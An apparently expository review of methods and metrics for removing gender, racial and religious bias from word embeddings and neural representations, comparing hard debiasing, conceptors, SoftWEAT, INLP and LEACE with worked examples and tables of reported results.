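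*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* proves that MAC can miss bias both when a set of words leans towards one group on average and when different words lean towards different groups. It advises against using MAC. This weakness may help explain why Schlender and Spanakis found that hard debiasing for religion did best on two other measures but poorly on MAC.

The paper proposes a replacement called SAME, which measures a word's component along the differences between one reference group and each of the others. To avoid counting overlapping bias twice, it removes the word's component along each difference before measuring the next. The score is zero only if the word is equally similar to every group, so SAME would detect the bias in the +0.3, 0 and −0.3 example.

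Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, raise a different objection, that the Reddit experiment had no control words. A MAC of 0.859 for religion means an average similarity of 0.141 between group words and stereotype words. They compared the same religion words with a list of neutral words, such as "hamburger" and "pencils", and found that 44% of the similarities were further from zero than 0.141. Their neutral list includes the religious words "eid" and "epistles", but the result still suggests that similarities of this size are common among unrelated words.

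They also separated two kinds of pairs that MAC averages together, those that match a group's word with its own stereotype ("jew" and "greedy") and those that match it with another group's stereotype ("quran" and "greedy"). For religion, a group's words were not systematically closer to its own stereotypes than to those of other groups, in the Reddit vectors or in two other widely used sets. The word lists are short, so these estimates are uncertain.

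Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that debiasing changed little about how close "muslim" was to its own stereotypes relative to other groups' stereotypes. The words "jew" and "christian" had been closer to their own stereotypes, but after debiasing they were closer to those of other groups. Equalising could produce this pattern because it makes "violent" equally close to "muslim", "jew" and "christian", but does not make "violent" and "greedy" equally close to "muslim". All three groups can therefore end up with the same associations, including those that previously applied mainly to Muslims.

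### Relative negative sentiment bias

In *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, Sweeney and Najafian proposed measuring bias with a simple classifier. They train it on the vectors of words that people have labelled positive or negative, then use it to predict the probability that each group's name is a negative word. The name of a religion or nationality should be neutral, so these probabilities should not differ between groups.

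If the classifier gives group $i$ a negative probability $f_i$, dividing by the total gives that group's share, $P_i = f_i / \sum_j f_j$. For $t$ groups, relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between these shares and equal shares of $1/t$:

$$\mathrm{RNSB} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} P_i \ln (t\,P_i)$$

Suppose the classifier gives three religions negative probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. Their shares of the total are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so RNSB is about 0.059, whereas equal probabilities would give 0. In RNSB, unlike in MAC, a high value for one group cannot cancel a low value for another. The individual shares also show which group fares worst.

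Sweeney and Najafian applied the measure to three widely used sets of word vectors:

| Attribute | GloVe | Word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
| Religion | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

The scores are comparable across each row, but not necessarily down each column, because an attribute with more groups can have a higher score. The maximum RNSB is $\ln t$, which is about 1.1 for three groups and 2.3 for ten.

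RNSB has other limits. It depends only on the ratios between groups, so probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 give the same score as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. If every group had a 0.9 probability of negative sentiment, the score would be zero. RNSB also measures only negative sentiment, so it can miss other stereotypes, such as an association between Asian people and engineering. The score also varies with the classifier's training, so Schlender and Spanakis averaged it over 20 runs.

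An improvement on any of these measures may not carry over to a practical application. In *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022) used Reddit vectors in a classifier that detects toxic comments, before and after applying five variants of hard debiasing to the vectors. Before debiasing, the disparities between groups in false-positive and false-negative rates added up to 0.64 for race and 0.37 for religion. No variant reduced either total by more than 0.01, and some increased it by 0.04 or 0.05.

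## Several attributes at once in word vectors

The simplest way to correct gender, racial and religious bias is to apply hard debiasing once for each attribute. But the bias directions of different attributes are rarely perpendicular, so a later correction can undo part of an earlier one. For example, if the gender direction is (1, 0) and the race direction is (0.6, 0.8), a word at (0, 1) has no gender component. Removing its race component of 0.8 moves it to (−0.48, 0.36), so it now leans towards one gender. Recalculating the race direction after the gender step avoids this, provided the gender step also neutralised the words that define race.

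The order of correction also matters in experiments. Cheng, Kim and Liu corrected the Reddit vectors in several orders and measured bias with MAC, where a score of 1 counts as unbiased. The score for religion rose from 0.859 to 0.937 when they corrected religion first, but only to 0.868 when they corrected race before religion. A student thesis at Utrecht University, *Study on Iterative Nullspace Projection Debiasing of Multiple Attributes of Word Embeddings*, compared successive and simultaneous correction of gender (two groups) and race (three groups). Simultaneous correction tended to give moderate results, while successive correction gave very good or very poor ones, depending on the order.

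### Averaging the directions

A joint method corrects every attribute in one step. One option is to average the attributes' bias directions and remove the result. Suppose gender is (1, 0) and race is (0, 1), so that their average is (0.5, 0.5):

| Gender and race components of a word | After removing the average | After removing both directions |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −0.4) | (0.4, −0.4) | (0, 0) |
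| (0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.4, 0) | (0.2, −0.2) | (0, 0) |

The word at (0.4, −0.4) is perpendicular to the average, so it keeps both components in full. The word at (0.4, 0), which had only a gender component, loses half of it and gains a race component.

The outcome also depends on an arbitrary choice of sign. Principal component analysis doesn't determine which end of an axis is positive, so it could equally well return (0, −1) for race. The average would then be (0.5, −0.5), which would remove all the bias from the word at (0.4, −0.4) and none from the word at (0.4, 0.4).

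### HardWEAT

Popović and colleagues built their stricter method, HardWEAT, on a weighted average. It has five steps:

1. Find one bias direction $v_c$ for each attribute $c$, the first principal component of its group words' offsets.
2. Run WEAT on every pair of groups within the attribute and average the effect sizes into a bias level $\delta_c$.
3. Average the directions, weighting each by its bias level: $\Omega = \sum_c \delta_c v_c \,/\, \sum_c \delta_c$.
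4. Remove the component along $\Omega$ from every neutral word.
5. Move the group words. Space the centres of an attribute's groups equally around a small circle, then space each group's words equally around a much larger circle centred on that group's point.

Step 1 keeps a single direction even for religion, although three groups generally need two. The weights in step 3 only change the direction of the average, so they do not fix the flaw in averaging. In the GloVe vectors, the bias levels were 0.62 for gender and 0.71 for race. If the two directions were perpendicular, the weighted average would miss a word at about (0.4, −0.35) instead of one at (0.4, −0.4). Popović and colleagues acknowledge that the average can work badly with more attributes, similar bias levels and wide angles between the directions. They suggest that users can set a different direction by hand.

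HardWEAT reduced the WEAT bias level to zero for gender, race and religion in all three sets of vectors tested. This is weak evidence, because the method was designed to minimise that measure. WEAT divides the difference between the groups' average associations by the spread of the associations. In step 5, the small circle determines the difference and the large circle determines most of the spread, so the effect size is close to zero whatever text the vectors were trained on.

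The drawback is that group words lose much of their relation to other words. HardWEAT reduced the GloVe vectors' score from 76.03 to 63.42 on RG65, a test that compares the similarity of word vectors with human ratings of 65 word pairs.

### Stacking the subspaces

Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022), in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, object that averaging can wash out what is unique to each attribute. They stack the subspaces instead, putting the directions of all the attributes into one list:

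$$B = B_{\text{gender}} \cup B_{\text{race}} \cup B_{\text{religion}}$$

The method uses two directions per attribute, six in all, and then neutralises and equalises as in ordinary hard debiasing. The directions add up across attributes, so if an attribute with $K$ groups needs $K - 1$ directions, then two gender groups, three racial groups and three religions need 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

The usual formula, which subtracts a word's component along each bias direction, only works when the directions are perpendicular. Otherwise it subtracts any overlap twice. With gender at (1, 0) and race at (0.6, 0.8), subtracting both components from a word at (1, 0) would give (−0.36, −0.48) instead of (0, 0). An implementation therefore has to replace the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same space before applying the formula.

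Cheng, Ge and Liu compared stacking with separate correction on the Reddit vectors, using MAC:

| Attribute | Before | Corrected alone | Corrected last, after the other two | All three jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.695 | 0.655 | 0.794 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.891 | 0.880 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.937 | 0.865 | 0.930 |

Joint correction scored better than successive correction for gender and religion. For race, joint correction left the score below its starting value, although that result was not statistically significant. Correcting only race and religion jointly raised the race score to 0.940, so adding gender seems to have caused the drop. Compared with correcting an attribute alone, correcting all three jointly improved the score only for gender.

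MAC cannot show whether the groups became more alike, but analogies give some independent support for joint correction. After successive correction for religion, race and gender, the vectors still completed "man is to chairman as woman is to secretary". In the top five analogies from the jointly corrected vectors, men and women got the same word each time, such as "stylist" or "clerk". Correcting for gender alone had the same result.

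Cheng, Ge and Liu suggest that successive corrections may cancel out because the subspaces lie in opposite directions. But a subspace that contains a vector also contains its opposite, so this explanation cannot be quite right. It is more likely that the first correction changes the set of directions, but their experiment does not isolate this cause.

### One direction close to every subspace

Cheng, Kim and Liu proposed a third option, JoSEC, which removes the single direction that lies closest to all the attributes' subspaces. If $v_{i1}, \dots, v_{iK}$ are the directions for attribute $i$, it chooses

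$$\hat{u} = \arg\max_{\|u\| = 1} \sum_{i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u \cdot v_{ik})^2$$

The squares make the sign of each direction irrelevant, which solves one problem with averaging. But JoSEC still removes only one direction. If gender is (1, 0) and race is (0, 1), every direction in their plane scores the same. Whichever one JoSEC removes, a word perpendicular to it keeps its bias. The removal is an ordinary linear projection, although Cheng, Kim and Liu call the approach nonlinear because of how it combines the subspaces.

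The method assumes that the subspaces for different attributes share a common direction. To support this, Cheng, Kim and Liu reduced pairs of subspaces to planes in three dimensions and observed that they intersected, but any two planes through the origin intersect in three dimensions, whatever the data. Cheng, Kim and Liu also calculated a direction from names typical of intersectional groups, such as Black women. JoSEC's direction was more similar to this direction than the gender or race subspace was, but most of the similarities were close to zero.

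They added up the MAC scores for gender, race and religion to compare the methods:

| Method | Total MAC |
|---|---|
| No correction | 2.374 |
| Sum of the subspaces | 2.368 |
| Average of the subspaces | 2.391 |
| Successive correction, best order | 2.481 |
| JoSEC | 2.534 |

The sum and the average point in the same direction, so they should give identical results once scaled to length 1. The different totals suggest that the experiment skipped this scaling, in which case the formula removes too much with the sum and too little with the average. The comparison also leaves out stacking. In the earlier experiment by Cheng, Ge and Liu, which used the same corpus and starting scores, the three joint scores for stacking add up to 2.604.

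JoSEC is also meant to reduce stereotypes about combinations of attributes. "Hair weaves", for example, is stereotypically associated with Black women, but not with women or Black people in general. Cheng, Kim and Liu tested this on six groups (African, European and Mexican American men and women), and JoSEC had the best MAC score, better even than hard debiasing that used names typical of each of the six groups.

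The geometry is a reason for caution about that result. Six groups can differ along five directions. Gender accounts for one and race for two, which leaves up to two directions for differences specific to a combination of gender and race. Stacking gender and race does not remove these directions. JoSEC does not remove them either, because its direction is a mixture of the gender and race directions and so lies inside the stacked subspace.

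### SoftWEAT

Popović and colleagues also proposed a gentler method, SoftWEAT, which avoids combining subspaces. It moves the group words away from their stereotypes, one group at a time:

1. Run WEAT and, by default, keep only the results with an effect size above 0.6 or below −0.6.
2. For each group, collect the attribute sets it leans towards, such as "violent" words, and find the first principal component of each set.
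3. Among the vectors perpendicular to all these components, choose the one, $n$, that lowers the WEAT scores most.
4. Add $\lambda(n - m)$ to each of the group's words, where $m$ is their mean, and to their nearest neighbours, for example the 20 closest.

The setting $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no shift) to 1 (the group's mean moves to $n$). Suppose the mean of the Muslim words is (0.6, 0.3), the "violent" direction is (1, 0) and $n$ is (0, 1). With $\lambda = 0.5$ the mean moves to (0.3, 0.65), which halves its "violent" component, and with $\lambda = 1$ it moves to (0, 1). All the words in the group shift by the same vector, so they keep their positions relative to one another.

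Moving a group away from one stereotype can move it towards another. Popović and colleagues give the example of male words that move away from science and end up closer to "aggressive". A stronger shift is therefore not always better, as their bias levels for religion show:

| Strength of the shift ($\lambda$) | GloVe | FastText | Word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
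| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

As $\lambda$ increases, the bias falls steadily in GloVe, but in FastText it is lowest at $\lambda = 0.4$ and then doubles. SoftWEAT damages the word vectors less than HardWEAT does. GloVe still scored 71.42 on RG65 with SoftWEAT at full strength.

Popović and colleagues also added a word associated with Islam or Christianity to the end of film reviews and measured how much a classifier's estimate of each review's sentiment changed. With the original vectors, the added words changed the estimates a lot but in no consistent direction. SoftWEAT reduced the variance of these changes by a factor of about 5.45 for GloVe vectors, even with $\lambda$ at 0.1.

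### Conceptors: joining soft projections with OR

Hard debiasing removes some directions completely and leaves the others alone. Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, shrink every direction by a different amount instead. They use a conceptor, a matrix $C$ that reproduces the main directions in a list of word vectors and suppresses the rest. If the $n$ vectors are the columns of $Z$ and $R = \frac{1}{n} Z Z^\top$, then

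$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and $\alpha$ is a setting called the aperture. Debiasing applies the opposite matrix, NOT $C = I - C$, to the vectors. If the listed words have an average squared component of $\sigma$ along one of their principal directions, NOT $C$ multiplies any word's component along it by $\alpha^{-2} / (\sigma + \alpha^{-2})$:

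| $\sigma$ | Multiplier with $\alpha$ = 2 | Multiplier with $\alpha$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

An analyst therefore does not have to decide how many directions to remove, but does have to choose $\alpha$, which makes a large difference.

To combine two lists, Karve and colleagues borrow the operations AND and OR from logic:

$$C_1 \wedge C_2 = (C_1^{-1} + C_2^{-1} - I)^{-1}, \qquad C_1 \vee C_2 = \neg(\neg C_1 \wedge \neg C_2)$$

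If both conceptors have the same aperture, substituting the formula for $C$ gives a simple result:

$$\neg(C_1 \vee C_2) = \alpha^{-2}\,(R_1 + R_2 + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

OR thus amounts to adding the two lists' $R$ matrices. The order of the lists makes no difference, and a direction they share is not subtracted twice. A short list counts as much as a long one, because each $R$ is an average over its own list. Suppose gender has $\sigma = 0.25$ along (1, 0), race has $\sigma = 0.25$ along (0, 1) and $\alpha$ is 2. The word at (0.4, −0.4), which averaging left unchanged, moves to (0.2, −0.2).

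Conceptors need only a list of words for each attribute, and the words don't have to be matched across groups. This helps with groups such as atheists, who have no equivalent of a church. However, $R$ is computed from the word vectors themselves, whereas hard debiasing uses the differences between groups. The largest direction in $R$ may therefore represent something that all the listed words share. For example, "he", "she", "uncle" and "aunt" all refer to people, and the conceptor would shrink that part of their meaning too.

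Karve and colleagues tested conceptors on gender with three lists: pronouns, a longer list of gendered words, and first names. These are the WEAT effect sizes for career and family:

| Vectors | Before | Hard debiasing, pooled lists | Conceptor, pooled lists | Conceptors joined with OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.78 | 1.20 | 0.35 | −0.51 |
| Word2vec | 1.81 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| FastText | 1.67 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

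OR gave the lowest values, but in GloVe it overshot and reversed the association. Hard debiasing did slightly better for science and arts in GloVe, where it reached −0.45, compared with 0.60 for OR. *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification* (Sedoc and Ungar, 2019) also recommends splitting a word list into more uniform parts and joining them with OR. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc, 2022) later applied conceptors to the language models BERT and GPT.

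Karve and colleagues proposed joining gender and race in the same way, but they corrected race separately in their experiments. Popović and colleagues joined gender, race and religion with OR. In GloVe, the bias levels fell from 0.62 to 0.24 for gender, from 0.71 to 0.43 for race and from 0.77 to 0.28 for religion. In FastText, the bias level for religion fell only from 0.60 to 0.54. SoftWEAT at full strength gave a lower bias level in seven of the nine comparisons and tied in one. Conceptors reduced the GloVe vectors' RG65 score to 68.73 but raised their score on SimVerb, a similarity test for verbs, from 28.74 to 36.78.

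### Three methods compared on religion

Schlender and Spanakis compared hard debiasing, conceptors and SoftWEAT on Christianity, Islam and Judaism. They corrected only religion, so their results concern multi-class debiasing, even though conceptors and SoftWEAT can also handle several attributes. In all three measures, 0 is the ideal score. They report MAC as its distance from 1, and RNSB measures how unequally a classifier assigns negative sentiment to the three religions:

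| Measure | Vectors | Before | Hard debiasing | Conceptor | SoftWEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | Word2vec | 0.395 | 0.001 | 0.171 | 0.316 |
| | GloVe | 0.676 | 0.038 | 0.063 | 0.410 |
| | ConceptNet | 0.767 | 0.004 | 0.303 | 0.836 |
| Distance of MAC from 1 | Word2vec | 0.118 | 0.110 | 0.004 | 0.078 |
| | GloVe | 0.168 | 0.156 | 0.000 | 0.119 |
| | ConceptNet | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
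| RNSB | Word2vec | 0.123 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.072 |
| | GloVe | 0.260 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.053 |
| | ConceptNet | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.018 |

Hard debiasing has the best WEAT and RNSB scores for every set of vectors, although its lead over conceptors on RNSB in GloVe is negligible. But it barely changes MAC, and makes it slightly worse in ConceptNet. Schlender and Spanakis therefore recommend conceptors, which do well on all three measures.

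That recommendation is based on MAC, which is the least suitable of the three for comparing groups. MAC reflects what the group words share, and conceptors shrink this shared part directly, while hard debiasing leaves it largely unchanged. Conceptors can therefore bring MAC close to 1 without making the religions any more alike.

The near-perfect RNSB scores for hard debiasing are also less impressive than they look. The sentiment classifier learns from neutral words, which no longer have any component in the religion subspace, so it normally learns to give that subspace no weight. Words in an equalised set, such as "church", "mosque" and "synagogue", differ only within that subspace, so the classifier then gives all three the same probability of being negative. Equal probabilities are not guaranteed for religious words outside the equalised sets.

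SoftWEAT did worst of the three methods on both WEAT and RNSB, in every set of vectors. Schlender and Spanakis suggest this is because it moves only the group words and their neighbours, while the other two edit the whole vocabulary. Adjusting $\lambda$ did not solve the problem. In word2vec, WEAT improved up to $\lambda = 0.6$ and then got worse, MAC improved at higher values, and RNSB tended to get slightly worse. RNSB was already much better than in the original vectors at $\lambda = 0$, when SoftWEAT only rescales the words to length 1. Rescaling may therefore explain part of the large effect that Popović and colleagues found on film reviews with $\lambda = 0.1$.

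The two comparisons rank SoftWEAT and conceptors differently, and the aperture $\alpha$ may be one reason. Schlender and Spanakis set it to 10, while Popović and colleagues used 2, which removes much less, in their film review test.

With three groups, a better overall score can also hide a change in which group fares worst. In the original word2vec vectors, the classifier was most likely to label words for Islam as negative. Hard debiasing, SoftWEAT and conceptors all narrowed the gaps between the religions. Conceptors reduced RNSB from 0.123 to 0.007, but they also made words for Islam the least likely to be labelled negative. RNSB does not reflect this reversal because it measures only how unequal the shares are, regardless of which religion has which share.

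## How many directions must be erased from a neural network's representations

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, from which its last layer computes the output. The language model BERT, for example, turns a short biography into 768 numbers, from which a simple classifier can predict the person's profession and also their sex. To find a bias subspace in word vectors, researchers needed matched words such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque". With representations of people, they can use labels instead, such as the sex of each biography's subject. They then have to determine how many directions to erase so that a linear classifier can no longer predict the label.

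### Repeated projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let classifiers find the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute. With two groups, it learns one weight vector $w$.
2. Remove the component along $w$ from every representation. The classifier now gives every input the same score.
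3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and stop when it does no better than always guessing the largest group.

Each round removes one direction when there are two groups, but can remove up to $K$ directions when there are $K$ groups, because the classifier can then have $K$ weight vectors.

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on word vectors. A linear classifier could initially tell male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy, which fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked differences, such as "she" minus "he", left accuracy at 80.7%. They then applied the method to 393,423 biographies of people in 28 professions, using 300 classifiers for the BERT representations. The average gap between men's and women's true-positive rates fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *IndicFairFace*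 (2026) applies the same loop to a vision-language model to reduce geographical bias.

Erasing the difference between just two groups takes many rounds, which *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) attributes to the type of classifier used, a support vector machine. The classifier's weight vector depends mainly on the examples near the boundary between the groups, so removing that vector can leave most of the difference between the groups' centres. The paper's alternative, Mean Projection, removes the difference between the two group means. It needs one projection for two groups and $n - 1$ for $n$ groups.

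Mean Projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at sorting words into male, female and neutral to 34.1%, and INLP reduced it to 34.9%. Guessing would give about 33%. INLP also raised the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings from 0.373 to 0.489, while Mean Projection left it at 0.373. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections to Mean Projection, so some of INLP's extra rounds seem to remove directions that have little to do with gender.

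### Why the means must be equal

*LEACE* (2023) proves that the means are the right target. Linear guardedness is the state in which no linear predictor can learn an attribute from a representation better than a constant guess. The theorem is that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean representation:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 1] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 2] = \dots = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = K]$$

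Here $X$ is the representation and $Z$ is the group. "Better" means a lower expected loss for any loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error or the logistic loss.

If all groups have the same mean representation, no linear predictor of the group can beat a constant guess. Replacing a linear predictor's outputs for each group with their average cannot increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Each group's average output equals the predictor's output at the group's mean, so equal means give every group the same output. That output is a constant guess that does at least as well as the original predictor.

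For the converse, suppose one group's mean differs from the overall mean. A predictor can then achieve a lower logistic loss than the best constant guess by starting from that guess and raising the group's score slightly in the direction of the difference.

The theorem is about loss, and a classifier can still be more accurate than chance. Suppose three people in one group have scores of −1, −1 and 2, and three in another have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups have a mean of 0, but a rule that assigns everyone above zero to the second group and everyone else to the first is right for four of the six.

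Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the representation and the group labels. Many affine maps, which multiply a representation by a matrix and add a constant, can achieve this. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the one that changes the representations least on average. For two groups, let $\delta$ be the difference between their means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the representations. The formula then reduces to

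$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\; \delta$$

In a simple example, two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, their covariance is 0.5, and two groups differ only in their mean on the first feature, so $\delta$ = (1, 0). An ordinary projection turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(0, x_2)$, with a mean squared change of 1. LEACE turns it into $(0.5\,x_2,\; x_2)$, with a mean squared change of 0.75. It replaces the first feature with its best linear prediction from the second, which has the same mean in both groups. Both methods erase one direction, but LEACE changes the data less.

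The difference between the number of dimensions LEACE and INLP remove grows with the number of groups. LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's representations to erase 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

### Counting the directions

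By the theorem, the $K$ group means must be made equal, which requires erasing every difference between them. This takes at most $K - 1$ directions, as with word vectors. With 2 sexes, 5 racial groups and 4 religions, guarding each attribute separately takes at most 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 directions, while guarding all 40 intersections takes up to 39.

| Attributes | Each attribute separately | All intersections |
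|---|---|---|
| Sex (2) | 1 | 1 |
| Sex (2), race (5) | 5 | 9 |
| Sex (2), race (5), religion (4) | 8 | 39 |
| Four attributes with two groups each | 4 | 15 |
| Ten attributes with two groups each | 10 | 1,023 |

Those 39 directions also cover the 89 partial and full combinations. For example, the mean for women is a weighted average of the means of the intersections that contain women, so if all the intersections have the same mean, women have that mean too. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) treats intersections this way, as the groups of a single larger attribute.

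The 31 extra directions capture effects specific to combinations of attributes. Sex and race can add 1 × 4 = 4, sex and religion 1 × 3 = 3, race and religion 4 × 3 = 12, and all three attributes together 1 × 4 × 3 = 12. If the effects of the attributes are additive, none of these directions is needed, and erasing 8 directions guards all 40 intersections. The difference between the means of Black and white women, for instance, would then be the same as that between Black and white men.

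Guarding intersections can also take more directions than guarding each attribute separately. Suppose Black women and white men have a mean of 1 on some feature, Black men and white women have a mean of −1, and the four groups are equally large. The means for women, men, Black people and white people are then all 0, so both attributes are guarded without any erasure. But the four intersections do not all have the same mean, so guarding them requires erasing one direction.

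These figures are upper limits, and real data may need fewer directions. The approach could still fail with many attributes, because ten could require erasing 1,023 directions and a BERT representation has only 768.

### Erasing attributes one after another

In word vectors, correcting for race after gender could bring back part of the gender bias, but an affine map cannot separate group means that are already equal. If a first map has given women and men the same mean, $m$, a second map, $r(x) = Px + b$, sends both means to $Pm + b$, whatever $P$ and $b$ are.

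Here, by contrast, the second map applies to everyone. Hard debiasing leaves words such as "he" and "she" in place, so a neutral word that regains a gender component moves closer to one of them. Hard debiasing also rescales each vector to length 1, which is not an affine map and can make equal means unequal. The later layers of a neural network can have the same effect, so *LEACE* erases an attribute throughout a language model by fitting a new eraser at every layer, in order, on the output of the layers it has already corrected.

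When attributes are erased one after another, a linear classifier may still be able to learn a later attribute if its direction was calculated before the earlier erasures. Suppose the difference between the group means is (1, 0) for sex and (0.6, 0.8) for race. Projecting out the sex direction changes the race difference to (0, 0.8). Projecting out the original race direction then leaves a difference of (−0.384, 0.288), so a linear classifier can still learn race. Recalculating the race direction after the first projection gives (0, 1), and projecting that out instead leaves no difference.

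Joint erasure avoids this problem by making the representation uncorrelated with the labels of all the attributes at once. But it causes no less distortion than successive LEACE steps, provided that the engineer refits each step on the output of the one before. LEACE replaces each feature with the closest linear combination of features that is uncorrelated with the erased labels. Projecting a point onto a plane, and then onto a line in that plane, gives the same result as projecting it straight onto the line. Similarly, erasing sex and then race, or race and then sex, gives the same map as erasing both at once. With INLP, the order can change the result, because the directions it erases depend on the classifiers it trains and on when it stops. This may be why the order of correction mattered so much in the Utrecht thesis.

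Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, tried erasing age (three groups) and gender jointly on more than 3,000 tweets. They measured how much a model's errors in predicting each tweet's sentiment varied between groups. Both disparities were small before erasure. With correct labels, their closed-form eraser reduced the gender disparity from 0.011 to 0.003, but the age disparity only from 0.031 to 0.029. INLP reduced the age disparity to 0.022 but increased the gender disparity to 0.017.

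Choosing what to preserve may be more useful. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) points out that linear guardedness determines which directions a map must erase but leaves the rest of the map open. Its method, SPLINCE, uses this freedom to keep the covariance between the representation and the label the classifier should predict. The benefit can disappear if the classifier is retrained, because an unregularised linear model then makes the same predictions as it would with any other map that erases the same directions.

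### Eighty groups and a rapid loss of rank

In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) extended INLP to several attributes. In each round, they trained one classifier per group, stacked the weight vectors and removed every direction the vectors spanned. They compared three sets of groups: those of each attribute separately, the full intersections, and all partial and full combinations.

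The first dataset contained about 33,000 tweets, which a model had to classify as hate speech or not. It recorded four attributes of each tweet's author, each with two groups: gender, age (above the median or not), location (in the United States or not) and race (white or other). Combining groups from one to four attributes gives 80 combinations, so each round reduced the representation's rank (its number of independent directions) by 80. After four rounds, the classifier's performance collapsed.

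The method causes the loss by erasing far more directions than the task requires. Four attributes with two groups each have 16 full intersections, so erasing 15 directions is enough to equalise their means, and therefore the means of all 80 groups. The 80 classification tasks largely overlap, but each classifier learns a slightly different weight vector, which the method treats as a new direction.

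As a remedy, Subramanian and colleagues removed only the principal component of the stacked weight vectors in each round. This gave a much more gradual trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

They compared this version with a model trained from the start under fairness constraints, which limit how far each group's true-positive rate can differ from the overall rate. Their second dataset contained about 20,000 biographies of nurses and surgeons, labelled by gender and by whether the person lived in a wealthy country. It is heavily stereotyped, since 90% of the surgeons are men and 87% of the nurses are women.

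For each method, they chose the version with the smallest average gap on development data that gave up no more than 5% or 10% of predictive performance. The gaps below are differences between a group's true-positive rate and the overall rate, across all partial and full combinations. These are the test results for hate speech:

| Method and groups corrected | F-score (5%) | Largest gap (5%) | Average gap (5%) | F-score (10%) | Largest gap (10%) | Average gap (10%) |
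|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.806 | 0.338 | 0.102 | 0.806 | 0.338 | 0.102 |
| INLP, each attribute | 0.763 | 0.333 | 0.079 | 0.732 | 0.242 | 0.076 |
| INLP, full intersections | 0.785 | 0.312 | 0.083 | 0.736 | 0.258 | 0.064 |
| INLP, all combinations | 0.778 | 0.453 | 0.086 | 0.737 | 0.199 | 0.054 |
| Constraints, each attribute | 0.777 | 0.230 | 0.048 | 0.724 | 0.274 | 0.031 |
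| Constraints, full intersections | 0.772 | 0.254 | 0.063 | 0.746 | 0.172 | 0.043 |
| Constraints, all combinations | 0.759 | 0.135 | 0.059 | 0.715 | 0.150 | 0.047 |

And for nurses and surgeons:

| Method and groups corrected | F-score (5%) | Largest gap (5%) | Average gap (5%) | F-score (10%) | Largest gap (10%) | Average gap (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.955 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.955 | 0.350 | 0.100 |
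| INLP, each attribute | 0.949 | 0.291 | 0.087 | 0.949 | 0.291 | 0.087 |
| INLP, full intersections | 0.956 | 0.313 | 0.090 | 0.956 | 0.313 | 0.090 |
| INLP, all combinations | 0.917 | 0.242 | 0.090 | 0.904 | 0.224 | 0.088 |
| Constraints, each attribute | 0.953 | 0.134 | 0.041 | 0.940 | 0.102 | 0.028 |
| Constraints, full intersections | 0.949 | 0.225 | 0.065 | 0.908 | 0.110 | 0.028 |
| Constraints, all combinations | 0.951 | 0.170 | 0.049 | 0.905 | 0.137 | 0.035 |

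Subramanian and colleagues conclude that INLP benefits from using intersections. The clearest support comes from hate speech at the 10% limit, where the average gap falls from 0.076 to 0.054 as the groups become finer. At the 5% limit, however, the finest groups give the worst results for INLP, and the largest gap rises to 0.453, which is higher than without correction. For nurses and surgeons, the average gap barely depends on the choice of groups.

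In their hate speech figures, the model constrained on all combinations of attributes has the smallest maximum gap, but the model constrained on each attribute separately has a lower average gap at both limits. They nonetheless describe the first model as the fairest on both measures.
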